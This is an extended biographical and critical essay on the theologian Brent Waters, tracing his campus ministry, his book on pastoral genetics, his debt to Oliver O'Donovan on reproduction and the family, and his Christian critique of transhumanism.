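# Brent Waters: the career and writings of a Christian ethicist of technology

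## Education, campus ministry and first work on genetics, to 1996

Brent Waters (born 1953) is an American theologian and a minister of the United Church of Christ, a liberal Protestant denomination. He taught Christian social ethics at Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary in Evanston, Illinois, from 2001 until he retired in 2022. People who read about religious responses to advanced technology come across his name because he wrote at length, and critically, about transhumanism.

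Christian social ethics is the study of how Christian belief bears on shared life, including family, medicine, economy, politics and technology. Many of its questions are everyday ones. Waters's own include what people owe to their loved ones and whether they should extend hospitality to strangers, according to *Brent Waters*, a profile on the religion website Patheos. He wrote about parents who have to act on a test result from a fetus before he wrote about transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, illness and death. The parents' decision is a family matter, but it also raises a small version of the transhumanist's question of how far people should take charge of the human body.

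### Campus ministry

Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary's *Ethics Professor, Rev. Dr. Brent P. Waters, Retires After 21 Years* (2022), a retirement notice, outlines his early career. Waters took a BA at the University of Redlands and then a Master of Divinity (MDiv) and a Doctor of Ministry (DMin) at the School of Theology at Claremont, both in southern California. The MDiv is the usual qualification for American Protestant clergy, and the DMin is a professional doctorate that deals more with the practice of ministry than with research. The United Church of Christ ordained him, according to Houston Centre's short biography, *Brent Waters*. He earned a research doctorate from Oxford only after sixteen years of work on university campuses.

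From 1979 to 1984 Waters was a campus minister at Iowa State University in Ames, working for United Ministries in Higher Education, a joint effort of several Protestant denominations. Because Iowa State is a public university, churches supply and pay for its campus ministers, who typically lead worship and study groups and meet privately with students who have problems. The university is known for engineering and agriculture, and Waters's interest in technology may have begun there, but this is a guess.

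In 1984 Waters returned to Redlands, a private university, where he served until 1995 as both chaplain and head of the Jameson Center for the Study of Religion and Ethics. The chaplain's office at Redlands today offers worship, pastoral care and counselling, encourages dialogue between faiths, and invites students to wrestle with "issues of ethics and values". The job was probably much the same in the 1980s. Waters later directed another centre for the study of moral questions, at Garrett.

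During his Redlands years, Waters began to publish on technology. In autumn 1990 the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS), a research institute in Berkeley, California, printed his article "Pilgrims and Progress: Technology and Christian Ethics" in its *Bulletin*. The title plays on John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, and the article is about technology in general, not genetics. It appeared six years before his book on genetics, which suggests that his wider interest in technology did not simply grow out of a chaplain's pastoral concern with genetics.

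Ronald Cole-Turner, who later became Waters's co-author, wrote the next article in the same issue, on science, technology and the education of religious professionals. Cole-Turner is also a United Church of Christ minister. He studied literature at Wheaton College and earned a doctorate in systematic theology at Princeton Theological Seminary, according to Pittsburgh Theological Seminary's *Professor Ron Cole-Turner Retires After 25 Years of Teaching*. By 1992 Waters was commenting on drafts of Cole-Turner's work on religion and the human genome.

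### The churches and genetic engineering

When the two men came to the subject, American churches had been arguing about it for most of a decade. In 1983 some 60 Christian leaders signed a resolution calling on Congress to prohibit engineering of the human germline, the cells that pass genes on to later generations. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who directed the Foundation on Economic Trends, wrote the text. *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983), in Christianity Today, reported that the signers ranged from Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority, on the religious right, to Jim Wallis of Sojourners, on the religious left. Such people had rarely united behind social legislation.

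The unity did not extend to genetic science as a whole. Three years later the National Council of Churches, the main alliance of American Protestant and Orthodox churches, took a much warmer tone. Its *Genetic Science For Human Benefit* (1986) opens by ranking genetic engineering among "the most significant scientific achievements in history". The World Council of Churches (1989) had other worries, and urged strict international controls on releasing engineered organisms into the environment and an end to genetic engineering in weapons research.

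Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?* (1987) compared a national survey with a poll taken that year at a conference of the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in the sciences. Nobody polled at the conference thought it morally wrong to alter human cells to treat disease, though 11 percent were unsure; in the national survey, 42 percent called it wrong. Eight in ten of the conference-goers opposed improving the intelligence or physical traits that children would inherit, compared with about half of the public. The conference-goers were at ease with science and were not a sample of Christians at large, but they were more willing than the public to use genetics for healing and less willing to use it for improvement. Much of the later debate over transhumanism concerns the same distinction between healing and improvement.

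The General Synod, the national assembly of Waters's United Church of Christ, passed resolutions on genetic technology in 1983 and 1987 and a fuller pronouncement in 1989, according to the church's *A Christian Response To Development in Genetic Technology*. Cole-Turner published a commentary on the 1989 pronouncement in the journal *Prism* in 1991, according to Counterbalance, a website on science and religion.

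Cole-Turner was relatively welcoming of genetic engineering. Counterbalance's *Genetics and Suffering* reports that the theologian Nancy Howell summarized his position at a 1998 conference in Seattle. She said he believed that God calls people to help transform nature for the better, and that genetic engineering is a natural extension of God's own creativity. She added that he thought unrestrained optimism unwise, since sin and greed affect this work like any other. When the entrepreneur Richard Seed announced plans to offer human cloning and claimed divine approval, Cole-Turner called cloning people "unsafe and irresponsible" and the claim blasphemous, in the United Church of Christ's *Scientist's views on God and cloning are 'outrageous,' says theologian-ethicist* (1998).

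### *Pastoral Genetics*

While synods and councils mostly debated what scientists and governments should do, parish clergy had a more immediate problem, because some parents were coming to them after prenatal tests found an abnormality. Edmund Santurri, in *The Ethics of Prenatal Diagnosis*, an essay for Lutheran readers, cites an estimate that tests could now detect more than 280 abnormalities in the womb, and adds that treatment before birth was possible only in rare instances. Most parents who received bad news therefore had to choose between continuing the pregnancy and ending it. The Los Angeles Times article *A 'Brave New World' of Genetics Leaves Clergy Fumbling for Answers* reported that clergy were hearing from heartsick parents who had wanted the child and were now considering abortion. A Catholic priest who counsels such families wrote in the magazine America that more than one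 woman had reached her pastor's door and turned back, fearing clumsy or unkind treatment.

*Pastoral Genetics* (Cole-Turner and Waters, 1996) is a book for clergy on how to respond to genetics and medical technology at the beginning of life, and above all on what a pastor can offer people coping with a difficult pregnancy. Cole-Turner and Waters explain the science in plain language, set out the religious and moral issues and urge clergy to join the discussion. The Pilgrim Press, the denomination's own publisher, issued the 170-page book.

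The opening story shows how much a pastor has to manage at once. Cynthia Fitch, who taught genetics at Seattle Pacific University, retold it at the 1998 conference, and Counterbalance's *The Need for Education* gives her version. A couple come to their pastor after a test shows that the fetus has the gene for cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease of the lungs and digestion. They end the pregnancy. Later, after much counselling and prayer, they decide to have another child, and the baby is healthy. The pastor wishes she could remember her high-school genetics and hopes never to face such a case again.

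Her regret about the genetics is reasonable. A child develops cystic fibrosis only if it inherits two mutated copies of the gene, one from each parent. Someone with one copy is a healthy carrier, so two parents may not know that their children are at risk. If both are carriers, each passes on the mutated copy half the time, so each child has a one in four chance of having the disease, a one in two chance of being a healthy carrier, and a one in four chance of inheriting no mutated copy. Hearing that a fetus "has the gene" is therefore not enough, because the disease requires two copies. Even a result showing two copies does not establish how ill the child will be, because, as Fitch pointed out, the severity of the disease often varies. A pastor does not have to explain all this as a genetic counsellor would, but one who does not understand it may comfort or frighten people about the wrong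 thing.

The couple's decision then strains the pastor's own convictions. In Fitch's words, she struggled "to advise on principles that might run contrary to her own". Robert Baumiller, a Catholic priest who was also chief of genetics at Georgetown University Hospital, told the Los Angeles Times that a counsellor with a pastoral bent must begin by listening, to find out what the person is going to do whatever the counsellor says. That is sound advice for a first meeting, but it helps less when the parents disagree, as they do in a similar cystic fibrosis case in Health Progress, a magazine for Catholic health care. The husband is adamantly against abortion, the wife thinks it sometimes justified, and they conceive before they have resolved the disagreement. When the test comes back positive, they have no shared decision for a pastor to support.

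The pastor's work in the opening story continued after the abortion. If both parents were carriers, the second pregnancy had the same one-in-four risk as the first. The couple had to decide on it knowing that risk and while still grieving, and much of the counselling and prayer was presumably about this decision. The baby was healthy, but the pastor could not have promised that.

In 1992, in work that Waters read in draft, Cole-Turner had offered one way to judge whether the couple's first decision was right. He suggested that a pregnancy with a serious genetic defect might have the same moral gravity as one that results from rape or incest, and that termination could then be permissible. Waters's comments on the draft do not show that he agreed. The argument also depends on a hard judgement about which defects count as serious, and that judgement is especially difficult when a disease varies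 in severity.

Other Christians objected to the whole practice. *Not Much Help*, a review in the conservative religious magazine First Things, argued that once doctors and parents treat testing followed by abortion as normal, "we train ourselves to love less heroically and more conditionally". On this view, parents have the lifelong task of loving the child they have been given, and routinely testing before accepting a child prepares them poorly for it. The objection has force because it blames no one couple and concerns the combined effect of many defensible decisions on a society's idea of parenthood. A pastor who attends only to the family in the room will not see that effect. But that family still needs help now, and a sermon on heroic love may be what the woman who came to the pastor feared.

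In his talk at the Seattle conference, two years after the book, Cole-Turner connected this kind of pastoral care with larger claims about technology. His subject was theodicy, the attempt to explain how a good and powerful God can allow suffering. He set out three Christian approaches and drew a lesson about technology from each. Followers of Augustine believe that the world was once perfect and human sin damaged it, so technology looks like repair. Followers of Irenaeus, a theologian of the early church, believe that creation began unfinished and is still growing. Cole-Turner said that when this view is combined with Darwin's theory of evolution, technology can look like a way to continue that growth almost without end. He feared that people had kept this second view but no longer saw Christ as the goal, which left them no standard for what a human being should become.

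Cole-Turner put his own hope in a third approach, which holds that God shares in suffering but does not explain it. Medicine may cure diseases, he said, but no technique will remove the suffering that comes from losing those we love. People therefore need to put some effort into "learning to live with limits, with loss, with death". The couple in the opening story illustrate this fairly well, since they grieved even though the test spared them a child with cystic fibrosis. It would be wrong to read Cole-Turner's talk into Waters's half of the book, but it does show that, in the circle where Waters worked, counselling bereaved parents was closely connected to doubting that technology could abolish human limits.

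*Pastoral Genetics* won a prize in 1997 from CTNS, the Berkeley institute that had printed Waters's article in 1990. The John Templeton Foundation paid part of the cost. Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary calls the award the "Templeton Prize for Outstanding Books in Theology and the Natural Sciences", a name easily confused with the much larger Templeton Prize, which goes to individuals. According to CTNS's *Outstanding Books in Theology and the Natural Sciences Prize*, each prize was worth $10,000, and 25 books won between 1996 and 2000. Most of the winners deal with cosmology, evolution or the relation of science to religion in general, and *Pastoral Genetics* is the only one with pastoral work in its title. By the time of the award, Waters had left the chaplaincy at Redlands and was teaching theology at Harris Manchester College, Oxford.

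## Oxford, Oliver O'Donovan and the ethics of having children, 1996 to 2001

Waters was lecturer in theology at Harris Manchester, an Oxford college for mature students, from 1996 to 1999, according to Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary. He then moved to Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, where Cole-Turner taught, and directed its Center for Business, Religion and Public Life until 2001. He also earned a DPhil, Oxford's research doctorate, which Baldwin dates to 2000 in a review of Waters's later book *From Human to Posthuman*. Part of the thesis went into Waters's *Reproductive Technology* (2001), a short book on childlessness, parenthood and medicine.

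Oliver O'Donovan, a Church of England priest, became Oxford's Regius Professor of Moral and Pastoral Theology in 1982, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Oliver O'Donovan (PhD DPhil FBA)*, and left for Edinburgh in 2006. Waters works in O'Donovan's tradition, whether or not O'Donovan supervised his thesis. In April 2008 Waters wrote an admiring profile of him for AFTE, a foundation that supports theological education. The profile is a good guide to what Waters took from O'Donovan.

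### Begetting and making

O'Donovan published *Begotten or Made?* in 1984, six years after the birth of the first child conceived by in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors join egg and sperm outside the body. His argument depends on a line in the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of faith that many churches still recite. In it, Christians affirm that Jesus Christ, the Son, is "begotten, not made" by God the Father. The bishops who adopted this wording wanted to rule out the view that the Son was only the highest of God's creatures. A father and the son he begets share the same kind of being, so the Son is God as the Father is God. Human beings do not share God's kind of being, because God made them.

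O'Donovan applies the distinction to human parents. People beget what is like themselves and make what is not. A carpenter decides what a table is for and how long its legs should be. In Waters's words, a created thing "bears the emblem of its creator's will", so it can never be its maker's equal. A begotten child can be its parents' equal because they did not design it. They received it much as their own parents received them. But if they come to think of the child as something they have made, it becomes an artifact of their will, and Waters says that an implicit alienation distorts the relationship.

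Waters's concern is how parents perceive a child, and it does not imply that a child conceived in a laboratory is a lesser human being. He thinks that many people in late-modern societies already perceive children as products. Reproductive technology makes this worse by separating sex from procreation. Contraception allows sex without procreation, and IVF allows the reverse. The body then matters mostly as a problem, when a couple is infertile, or as a resource, when someone donates eggs or sperm or carries a child for others.

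The weakest step is the inference from the technique to an attitude toward children. Parents who have been through years of treatment may feel more keenly than most that a child is a gift, and Waters's profile contains no evidence about how such parents see their children. He could answer, like the conservative critics of prenatal testing, that the harm is to a society's idea of a child and not to any one family. But such a harm is very diffuse and hard to weigh against what a child means to a couple.

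O'Donovan saw IVF as part of a wider modern project of using technology to bring nature under the human will. He reasoned that if people make their babies, they can also remake their bodies, their identities and their political institutions, and nothing about being human is simply given. Waters later used this reasoning to argue against transhumanism.

### Why created order still counts

Many people would reply that nature is no guide here, since infertility and cystic fibrosis are both natural and few people think doctors should leave either alone. O'Donovan needed to explain why anything natural should guide conduct, and did so in *Resurrection and Moral Order* (1986).

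O'Donovan believes that God gave the world a structure and purposes, a created order that people discover rather than invent. Sin and death give reason to doubt this order, but his central thesis is that God vindicated it by raising Jesus from the dead. Waters explains that if the resurrection had been only a reward for a good life, Jesus would be little more than a heroic figure, and his resurrection would have no consequences for anyone else. But Christians also believe in the incarnation, the doctrine that God became a human being with a body in Jesus. O'Donovan concludes that Jesus stands for the whole created order, which shares his fate. By raising him, God refuses to let human beings "uncreate" what he has created.

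From this O'Donovan develops what he calls a natural ethic, in which people act well when they respect the purposes of things. Waters's plainest example is banking, which exists to enable economic exchange, not fraud. He treats having children in the same way. It is natural, he says, for women and men to be drawn to each other and to beget children, but the purpose of the desire is for a couple to share what they are with a new person, whom they receive as "entrusted to their care", rather than to fulfil their will to make a child.

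Waters calls the natural ethic "neither preservationist nor restorationist", so it does not call for a return to, for example, an older kind of family or a life with less medicine. In his view, Christians should direct the world towards its destiny rather than keep it as it is or try to recover a lost perfection, because God has vindicated creation but has not yet fully redeemed it. He describes that destiny as a new heaven and earth and "not a rebuilt Garden of Eden". This draws on eschatology, Christian teaching about the final destiny of human beings and the world, and it limits what anyone should expect of a family. Waters says that parents and children will in the end be sisters and brothers in Christ, which gives their equality a second basis, besides the fact that one begets the other.

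Someone who does not believe in the resurrection has little reason to accept any of this, and a believer still has to decide where treatment stops and manufacture begins. A surgeon who opens a woman's blocked fallopian tubes seems to be serving the created order. Whether a doctor who fertilises her egg in a dish with her husband's sperm also serves it depends on which parts of procreation belong to its purpose and which are only the usual means of achieving it.

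### *Reproductive Technology* and adoption

In *Reproductive Technology*, Waters proposed a framework for such judgements, which he called "procreative stewardship". A steward looks after something that belongs to someone else and has to answer for it. Applied to children, the word implies that parents do not own a child, and that a childless couple has suffered a loss but not an injustice. A steward also has to act, so the term leaves room for decisions about conception and medicine that an appeal to nature alone would not.

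Waters still held the underlying idea after he retired. In an interview on the podcast Chasing Leviathan, he described people who live good lives as those who have embraced life as a gift, though perhaps not the one they were expecting, and for whom it has not become "an artifact of their will". He had used almost the same phrase in 2008 about the child in O'Donovan's argument.

Adoption starts with a child who already exists and needs parents, and adults respond to that need. On Waters's premises, assisted reproduction changes adoption even for people who never use it. A couple who cannot conceive can now compare adoption with IVF, donated eggs or sperm, and surrogacy on cost, waiting time, chance of success and genetic connection. Adoption becomes one more option for adults who want a child, often chosen after the others have failed. The couple may still make excellent parents, but they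 considered which method would suit them before they considered the child's need.

Assisted reproduction also invites quality control, because people who commission a child, unlike those who receive one, may well have a specification to check it against. They can choose a donor for health, looks or education, and doctors can test embryos before placing one in the womb. Suppose the couple in the opening story of *Pastoral Genetics*, both carriers of cystic fibrosis, had gone to a clinic before their first pregnancy. Doctors could have created several embryos, tested them and transferred only one without two mutated copies of the gene. That would probably have spared the couple an abortion, but it would also have meant accepting a child on condition that it passed a test. On O'Donovan's argument, parents who set conditions are acting as makers. Waters told Chasing Leviathan that nobody can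 love without risk, and he counted parenthood among the risks. This reasoning is persuasive about parents who want a tall or clever child, but much less so about parents who want to spare a child a grave disease. Any convincing account of stewardship has to treat the two differently.

Adoption is also a difficulty for O'Donovan's side of the argument, because it too separates sex and birth from bringing up a child. If that separation were the whole problem, adoption would be as suspect as surrogacy, but O'Donovan's followers do not think it is. *An Introduction to Reproductive Technologies*, from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, cites him to support the view that adoption is "not a lesser form of parentage". It also refers to Waters's book on the family where it calls biology relevant but not decisive for parenthood.

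The Christian Century reports that Gilbert Meilaender, an American ethicist who also writes on reproduction, rejects the inference that if adoption can create a family, a couple may also have a child using donated sperm. He rejects it because the new techniques separate the relational good of marriage from the procreative one. One might add that adoptive parents are responding to a separation that has already happened, while a couple who use a donor arrange one in advance. This distinction supports a fair objection to donors and surrogates, but a much weaker one to a married couple who use their own egg and sperm, because their child has no absent parent. To object to that couple, O'Donovan has to rely instead on the attitude that he thinks the technique encourages.

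### The family in political thought

*The Family in Christian Social and Political Thought* (Waters 2007) extended the argument from reproductive medicine to political theory. Waters had moved to Garrett by the time Oxford University Press published it. He complains that the family has virtually disappeared from both late liberal thought and Christian social thought. "Liberal" here means a tradition that starts from the free individual, not the American left. Waters blames the liberal tradition's fixation on individual autonomy, which he traces from Thomas Hobbes and John Locke in the seventeenth century, through Immanuel Kant, to the twentieth-century theorists John Rawls and Susan Moller Okin.

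On Waters's reading, late liberals regard human associations solely as the outcome of what autonomous individuals will. This describes a chess club or a business partnership reasonably well, but it fits a family badly, since children don't agree to be born or choose their parents, and a father still has a duty to his sick child even if he would no longer choose to take it on. The mistake resembles the one O'Donovan found in reproductive technology, where the child seems to be made by the adults' will, as the family does in liberal theory.

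In the AFTE profile, Waters reports O'Donovan's view that authority and freedom depend on each other, so that children without parental authority are not free to mature. But parents are themselves under authority, and their children have a claim on them to exercise parental authority properly. By contrast, if only consent can justify authority, a mother's power over a three-year-old looks suspect.

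Okin is a difficult opponent for Waters. Like him, she complained that political theorists had neglected the family, but she wanted them to ask whether it was just, above all to women. Waters calls the family the most basic and natural human association, which does not answer her question and may discourage people from asking it. O'Donovan's natural ethic gives Waters a partial defence. If families have a purpose, people can judge a particular family by how well it serves that purpose, and a household that depends on one member working to exhaustion presumably serves it poorly.

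For his alternative, Waters drew on O'Donovan and three older writers. Johannes Althusius, an early seventeenth-century German Calvinist, thought that small associations, beginning with the household, join to form larger ones and finally the state. His contemporary, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, based law on humans' natural sociability. The twentieth-century Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd held that family, church and state each have their own task, which the others may not take over. Waters uses all three to describe a society that contains more than individuals and a government.

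Waters contends that properly ordered families are oriented towards broader spheres of human association, so the family he has in mind is not a refuge from that society. Some Catholic writers were thinking along similar lines. In *Family Ethics*, Rubio (2013) reports that the theologian David Matzko McCarthy prefers an "open home", whose members depend on others and give freely, to a more isolated "closed home" that relies more on the market.

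Other scholars took the book seriously. Don Browning (2008), whom Rubio credits with doing much to make the family a respectable academic subject, wrote a seven-page review for *Studies in Christian Ethics*. Sondra Wheeler (2011) and Abigail Rian Evans (2012) reviewed it for the *Scottish Journal of Theology*.

Robin Gill (2009) raised the most searching objection, in the *Journal of Theological Studies*. He called the book much needed and praised Waters for knowing the biblical, historical and contemporary accounts of the family far better than most writers on the subject. But he suspected that drawing one coherent understanding from them, as Waters wanted to do, was "finally an impossible task". The accounts may be incommensurable, with no common standard for reconciling them. Gill added that this would explain why so many denominations are divided over the family and cannot settle the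 matter.

O'Donovan's work contains the beginnings of a reply. As First Things' *family values* (2017) summarizes him, Jesus was mainly critical of the family and attacked its claims to religious and social loyalty. The apostles then re-imagined it to suit the gospel. Christians today defend it, and O'Donovan thinks they are right to, because modern Western life is eroding families along with other close communities. On this account, Christians have said different things about the family because they faced different dangers, so the differences need not be contradictions. This addresses some of the tensions Gill had in mind, but it does little to explain the quarrels within present-day churches, where people who face the same dangers still disagree about divorce or same-sex marriage.

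Waters returned to the problem in a 2012 article, "Is There a Normative Christian Family?" Rubio cites it alongside the work of Angelo Scola, an Italian cardinal whom she places among the theologians who defend the traditional form of marriage and start from doctrine. She contrasts them with others who start from the experience of married people. Michael Lawler and Todd Salzman, two theologians who care about that experience, complained that the American Catholic bishops had written about marriage with a "lack of any input by married believers". A critic could say something similar of Waters's book on the family. Although he had spent sixteen years as a campus minister and chaplain, he argued largely from the history of ideas, working mainly through texts from Greek and Roman authors to the Puritans and the modern liberals.

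### The volume for O'Donovan

In 2015 Waters and Robert Song, a professor at Durham University, edited *The Authority of the Gospel*, a collection of essays to mark O'Donovan's retirement. The contributors are former students, colleagues and academic peers, according to Shatzer's (2015) review. The bookseller Koorong lists Waters among them, along with Rowan Williams, a former archbishop of Canterbury.

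Shatzer thought the strongest essays included Nigel Biggar's defence of the Iraq War, John Witte's study of how Scottish philosophers supported traditional marriage law, and Song's chapter on body integrity identity disorder. People with this disorder feel that a healthy part of their body is not theirs, and some want a surgeon to remove it. The disorder is a hard case for anyone who agrees with O'Donovan and Waters that the body is given and not raw material for the will. Shatzer warned readers not to expect much new from O'Donovan, whose closing essay on self-love is almost identical to a chapter in one of his books.

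In their *Introduction*, Song and Waters (2015) wanted the contributors to do more than repeat O'Donovan's views. They wrote that anyone who wishes to honour him "cannot remain content with reciting but must risk one's own exposition".

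## The Stead Center and the books on transhumanism, 2001 to 2014

At Garrett-Evangelical, as at Redlands, Waters combined teaching with running an ethics center. The Jerre L. and Mary Joy Stead Center for Ethics and Values is named after the couple who endowed it. Jerre Stead had run technology companies. The seminary's *Stead Center for Ethics and Values* describes the center as bringing together its own staff, graduate professional schools, local pastors and lay people, and as drawing no sharp line between theory and practice. According to the seminary, the center under Waters held conferences and lectures on medical technology at the beginning and end of life, experiments on human beings, war and religion, economics and the environment.

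Waters directed the center from the start of his time there but received the associated professorship later. The publisher of *From Human to Posthuman* listed him as an assistant professor, and a reviewer called him an associate professor in 2008. By the time he wrote *Man Reconstructed* (2013) for a Lutheran journal, he was the Stead Professor of Christian Social Ethics. He was the first to hold the chair, since Garrett-Evangelical's *Dr. Kate Ott Named Jerre and Mary Joy Stead Professor* describes his successor as the second.

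### From providence to progress to process

A posthuman is a being that technology has changed so much that it no longer counts as human in the ordinary sense. Waters often says "posthumanism" where most people say "transhumanism". In *From Human to Posthuman* (2006), his first book on the subject, he wanted to explain why anyone would find the idea attractive, and he started his account with the year 1563.

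The Heidelberg Catechism, a set of questions and answers for teaching the Protestant faith, appeared that year. It taught that rain and drought, health and sickness come "not by chance but by his fatherly hand", and that believers should respond with patience and gratitude. Waters is struck that it never suggests people might study nature to suffer less. In the early eighteenth century the American preacher Jonathan Edwards explained such events more fully. When a balcony collapsed during a Sunday service in Northampton and nobody died, Edwards credited God, but he also described the decayed beams, the severe winter and the warm spring that followed. By the nineteenth century the theologian James McCosh had to defend providence against new scientific theories before he could teach it. Waters says God seems "more a decorative ornament than a necessary governor" in McCosh's system.

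Waters calls this the shift from providence to progress, in which science displaced religion as the main influence on Western culture. A second shift, from progress to process, began in the late nineteenth century, when technology started to displace science. Process, unlike progress, is change that need not have a destination.

His evidence is mostly about which fields people appeal to when they want to give their own work authority. Early seventeenth-century scientists appealed to theology to support their claims, and by the late nineteenth century theologians often appealed to science. Inventors once called their work applied science to make it respectable, whereas scientists now justify pure research by the technology it may produce. The test is ingenious, but it shows only what people say when they want money or respect. A physicist who promises useful devices in a grant application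 may still care mainly about physics.

### George Grant and mastery

Waters then relied on George Grant, a Canadian philosopher who died in 1988. Grant thought technology had become the way modern people exist, though most people think of it as a collection of tools that they pick up and put down. Waters repeatedly quotes his line that "we are technological civilisation". On the podcast Chasing Leviathan, Waters explained that for Grant technology is about mastering nature and human nature, and that people who seek mastery usually end up enslaved. He also quoted "Take what you want, said God, take it and pay for it", a Spanish proverb that Grant was fond of.

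In *Man Reconstructed*, Waters combines Grant with O'Donovan to explain why mastery should enslave the master. He argues that if people design their descendants, those descendants can never be free of their designers' intentions, whereas a begotten child can. If people redesign themselves, they become artifacts as well as makers, and have to live with whatever they once thought was an improvement. Waters had taken the distinction between begetting and making from O'Donovan, and Grant helped him explain why a whole civilisation would want to make everything, including itself.

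Grant also shaped Waters's reading of Friedrich Nietzsche, according to Jennifer Baldwin's 2008 review of *From Human to Posthuman*. In Waters's view, late modern people no longer believe that the world has a purpose but cannot fully accept a world without one, and he traces their materialism and violence to this. Technique then becomes an end in itself. If everything is information, and information has no meaning of its own, people may rearrange anything as they like, including human beings.

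### The quest for immortality

In *Man Reconstructed*, Waters describes three routes by which transhumanists hope to reach immortality, each meant to make up for the failings of the one before. The first is biological. Human cells can divide only a limited number of times, because the telomeres, the protective ends of their chromosomes, shorten at each division. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, hopes to re-engineer cells to remove such limits. If that fails, the second route is to replace worn-out organs and limbs with artificial ones. But such a body can still break down or have an accident, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec propose a third route, in which a machine scans the information in the brain and copies it to a computer, with backups. Moravec reasons that a person is a pattern of information and the rest is "mere jelly", so the person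 survives if the pattern does.

Waters replies that the mind develops together with the brain and the rest of the body, and that there is little evidence of what kind of inner life would remain if the mind were separated from them. His argument does not depend on whether any of this will work, which he says he cannot judge because he is not an engineer. He is more interested in how the hope affects people now, and quotes the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who distrusted the dream of a mind without a body: "People become posthuman because they think they are posthuman." In *The Future of the Human Species Part 1* (2010), an essay for CBHD, Waters illustrates her point with the example of someone who expects a short, healthy life and so will spend money freely, whether or not the expectation is correct.

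### Why other critics fail

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, had already warned that the new technologies would dehumanise people, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had appealed to human dignity. Baldwin reports that Waters sympathised with both but thought that neither would dissuade a transhumanist. This seems right, since a warning that technology would end the human condition will not deter someone who sees that condition as a disease to be cured.

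Waters thought theologians had a better chance, because transhumanists already hold theological beliefs, without acknowledging them, about what is wrong with human beings and what would save them. Yet he found that some of the theologians most comfortable with science could not help. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was producing a layer of thought around the earth, the "noosphere", and was heading towards a final unity he called the Omega Point. Philip Hefner, an American Lutheran, describes human beings as "created co-creators", whom God made to share in shaping the world. Arthur Peacocke, an English biochemist and priest, emphasised that God continues to create within natural processes.

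Waters argues that all three leave the future open for human ingenuity to fill and so support the drive for mastery that they ought to question. He calls the result "posthuman discourse with a pronounced Christian dialect". Some support for this comes from Moravec, who also uses the name Omega Point, in his case for the time when artificial life will have turned the universe into pure mind.

The verdict is harsh on Hefner, because a co-creator whom God has created still answers to God, and Waters's own "procreative steward" also has work to do. Waters's underlying complaint is that these theologians say too little about Christ and therefore have no standard for judging what people create. Cole-Turner had expressed a similar fear in his 1998 talk. The two co-authors were still close on this point, although Cole-Turner's more favorable view of genetic engineering is much nearer to Hefner's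 than to Waters's.

### The answer from Christ, and Baldwin's objection

Waters's alternative is that Jesus Christ reveals where the world came from, how its history unfolds and where it is going. He built this on O'Donovan's theology and on the work of William Pollard, an American physicist and priest. He told Nigel Bovey, in *Posthumanism, technology and immortality* (2014), that he had come across O'Donovan by accident, when he forgot to cancel a book-club subscription and *Resurrection and Moral Order* arrived. Waters was already an ordained minister, and he finished the book irritated because he felt he now had to either walk away from Christianity or take it seriously.

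If God has settled the destiny of the world, human beings do not have to manufacture it. They have what Waters calls limited dominion, a real authority over nature that is itself under God's authority. He therefore welcomes new technology as long as it does not destroy the image of God in humanity. This rule is easy to apply to a pacemaker, and Waters would presumably say that copying a mind to a computer would break it. It is harder to apply to an implant that improves a healthy person's memory.

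Baldwin, of the Lutheran School of Theology at Chicago, where Hefner had taught, praised Waters's analysis and found his picture of the transhumanist future disturbing, but she doubted his remedy. If theology has lost as much cultural influence as he says, she wrote, his proposal "will likely fall on deaf ears". Waters is open to this objection because he faults Kass and Fukuyama for failing to persuade transhumanists, and an argument from the resurrection will surely persuade even fewer of them than an appeal to dignity.

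Waters also wrote for Christians. *Man Reconstructed* appeared in *Concordia Theological Quarterly*, the CBHD essay was for Christians interested in bioethics, and Bovey interviewed him for the Salvation Army. He worried that such readers would find the promise of endless life attractive. An argument from the resurrection is familiar to them, but he admitted in *Man Reconstructed* that it would not be "an easy sell" in the public square.

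Some of his arguments also work without Christian premises, such as his objection to Max More's use of Nietzsche. More, a leading transhumanist, wants each person to design an ideal self, which he identifies with Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or higher human being. Waters points out that Nietzsche's hero learns to love his fate, including the suffering and death that More wants to escape.

Waters's argument about birth is also open to anyone. He borrows the word "natality" from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used it for the fact that people are born and that each birth can begin something new. Waters says that if survival becomes everyone's main aim, a child's birth holds no promise and only reminds people that they will die, and the future becomes a long extension of the present. Transhumanists could reply that people who live for centuries may still want children, but they would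 have to explain how newcomers could change institutions whose leaders never leave.

Waters is less convincing when he predicts intolerance. Drawing on John Passmore's history of the idea of perfection, he argues that people who pursue perfection come to despise those who cannot or will not attain it, and he mentions eugenics. But eugenicists imposed one standard on everybody, while More wants individuals to choose their own. Waters would need to show how private choices lead to public pressure. He concedes that transhumanists do not endorse cruelty. Baldwin's objection therefore holds against Waters's remedy, at least outside the churches, but much of his diagnosis can still persuade people who do not share his faith.

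### *This Mortal Flesh*

Around 2006, the most prominent promises about the body came from medicine. Researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue from stem cells obtained by destroying early embryos. Waters recalled on Chasing Leviathan that there was "giddy talk" of a golden age in which doctors would solve all the problems of having a body. He wrote *This Mortal Flesh* (2009) to say that it would probably not be so easy, and that perhaps God meant people to have bodies. The book collects essays and lectures on subjects such as reproductive medicine, genomics, cloning and longer life. The eighth of its nine chapters is about the future of the human species.

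In the same interview he said that doctors used to treat the body as an object of care but are slowly coming to treat it as a problem to be solved, a change he had come to take more seriously since writing the book. He gave the example of his own knee operation, where the surgeon was good but looked only at the knee and could not help with related trouble during the recovery. When a patient can't be cured, the attempt to solve the problem has failed, but a nurse or a pastor can still care for the patient well. Every doctor who sees ageing only as a problem will eventually fail to solve it, and on this view the transhumanist sees ageing the same way but refuses to accept the failure.

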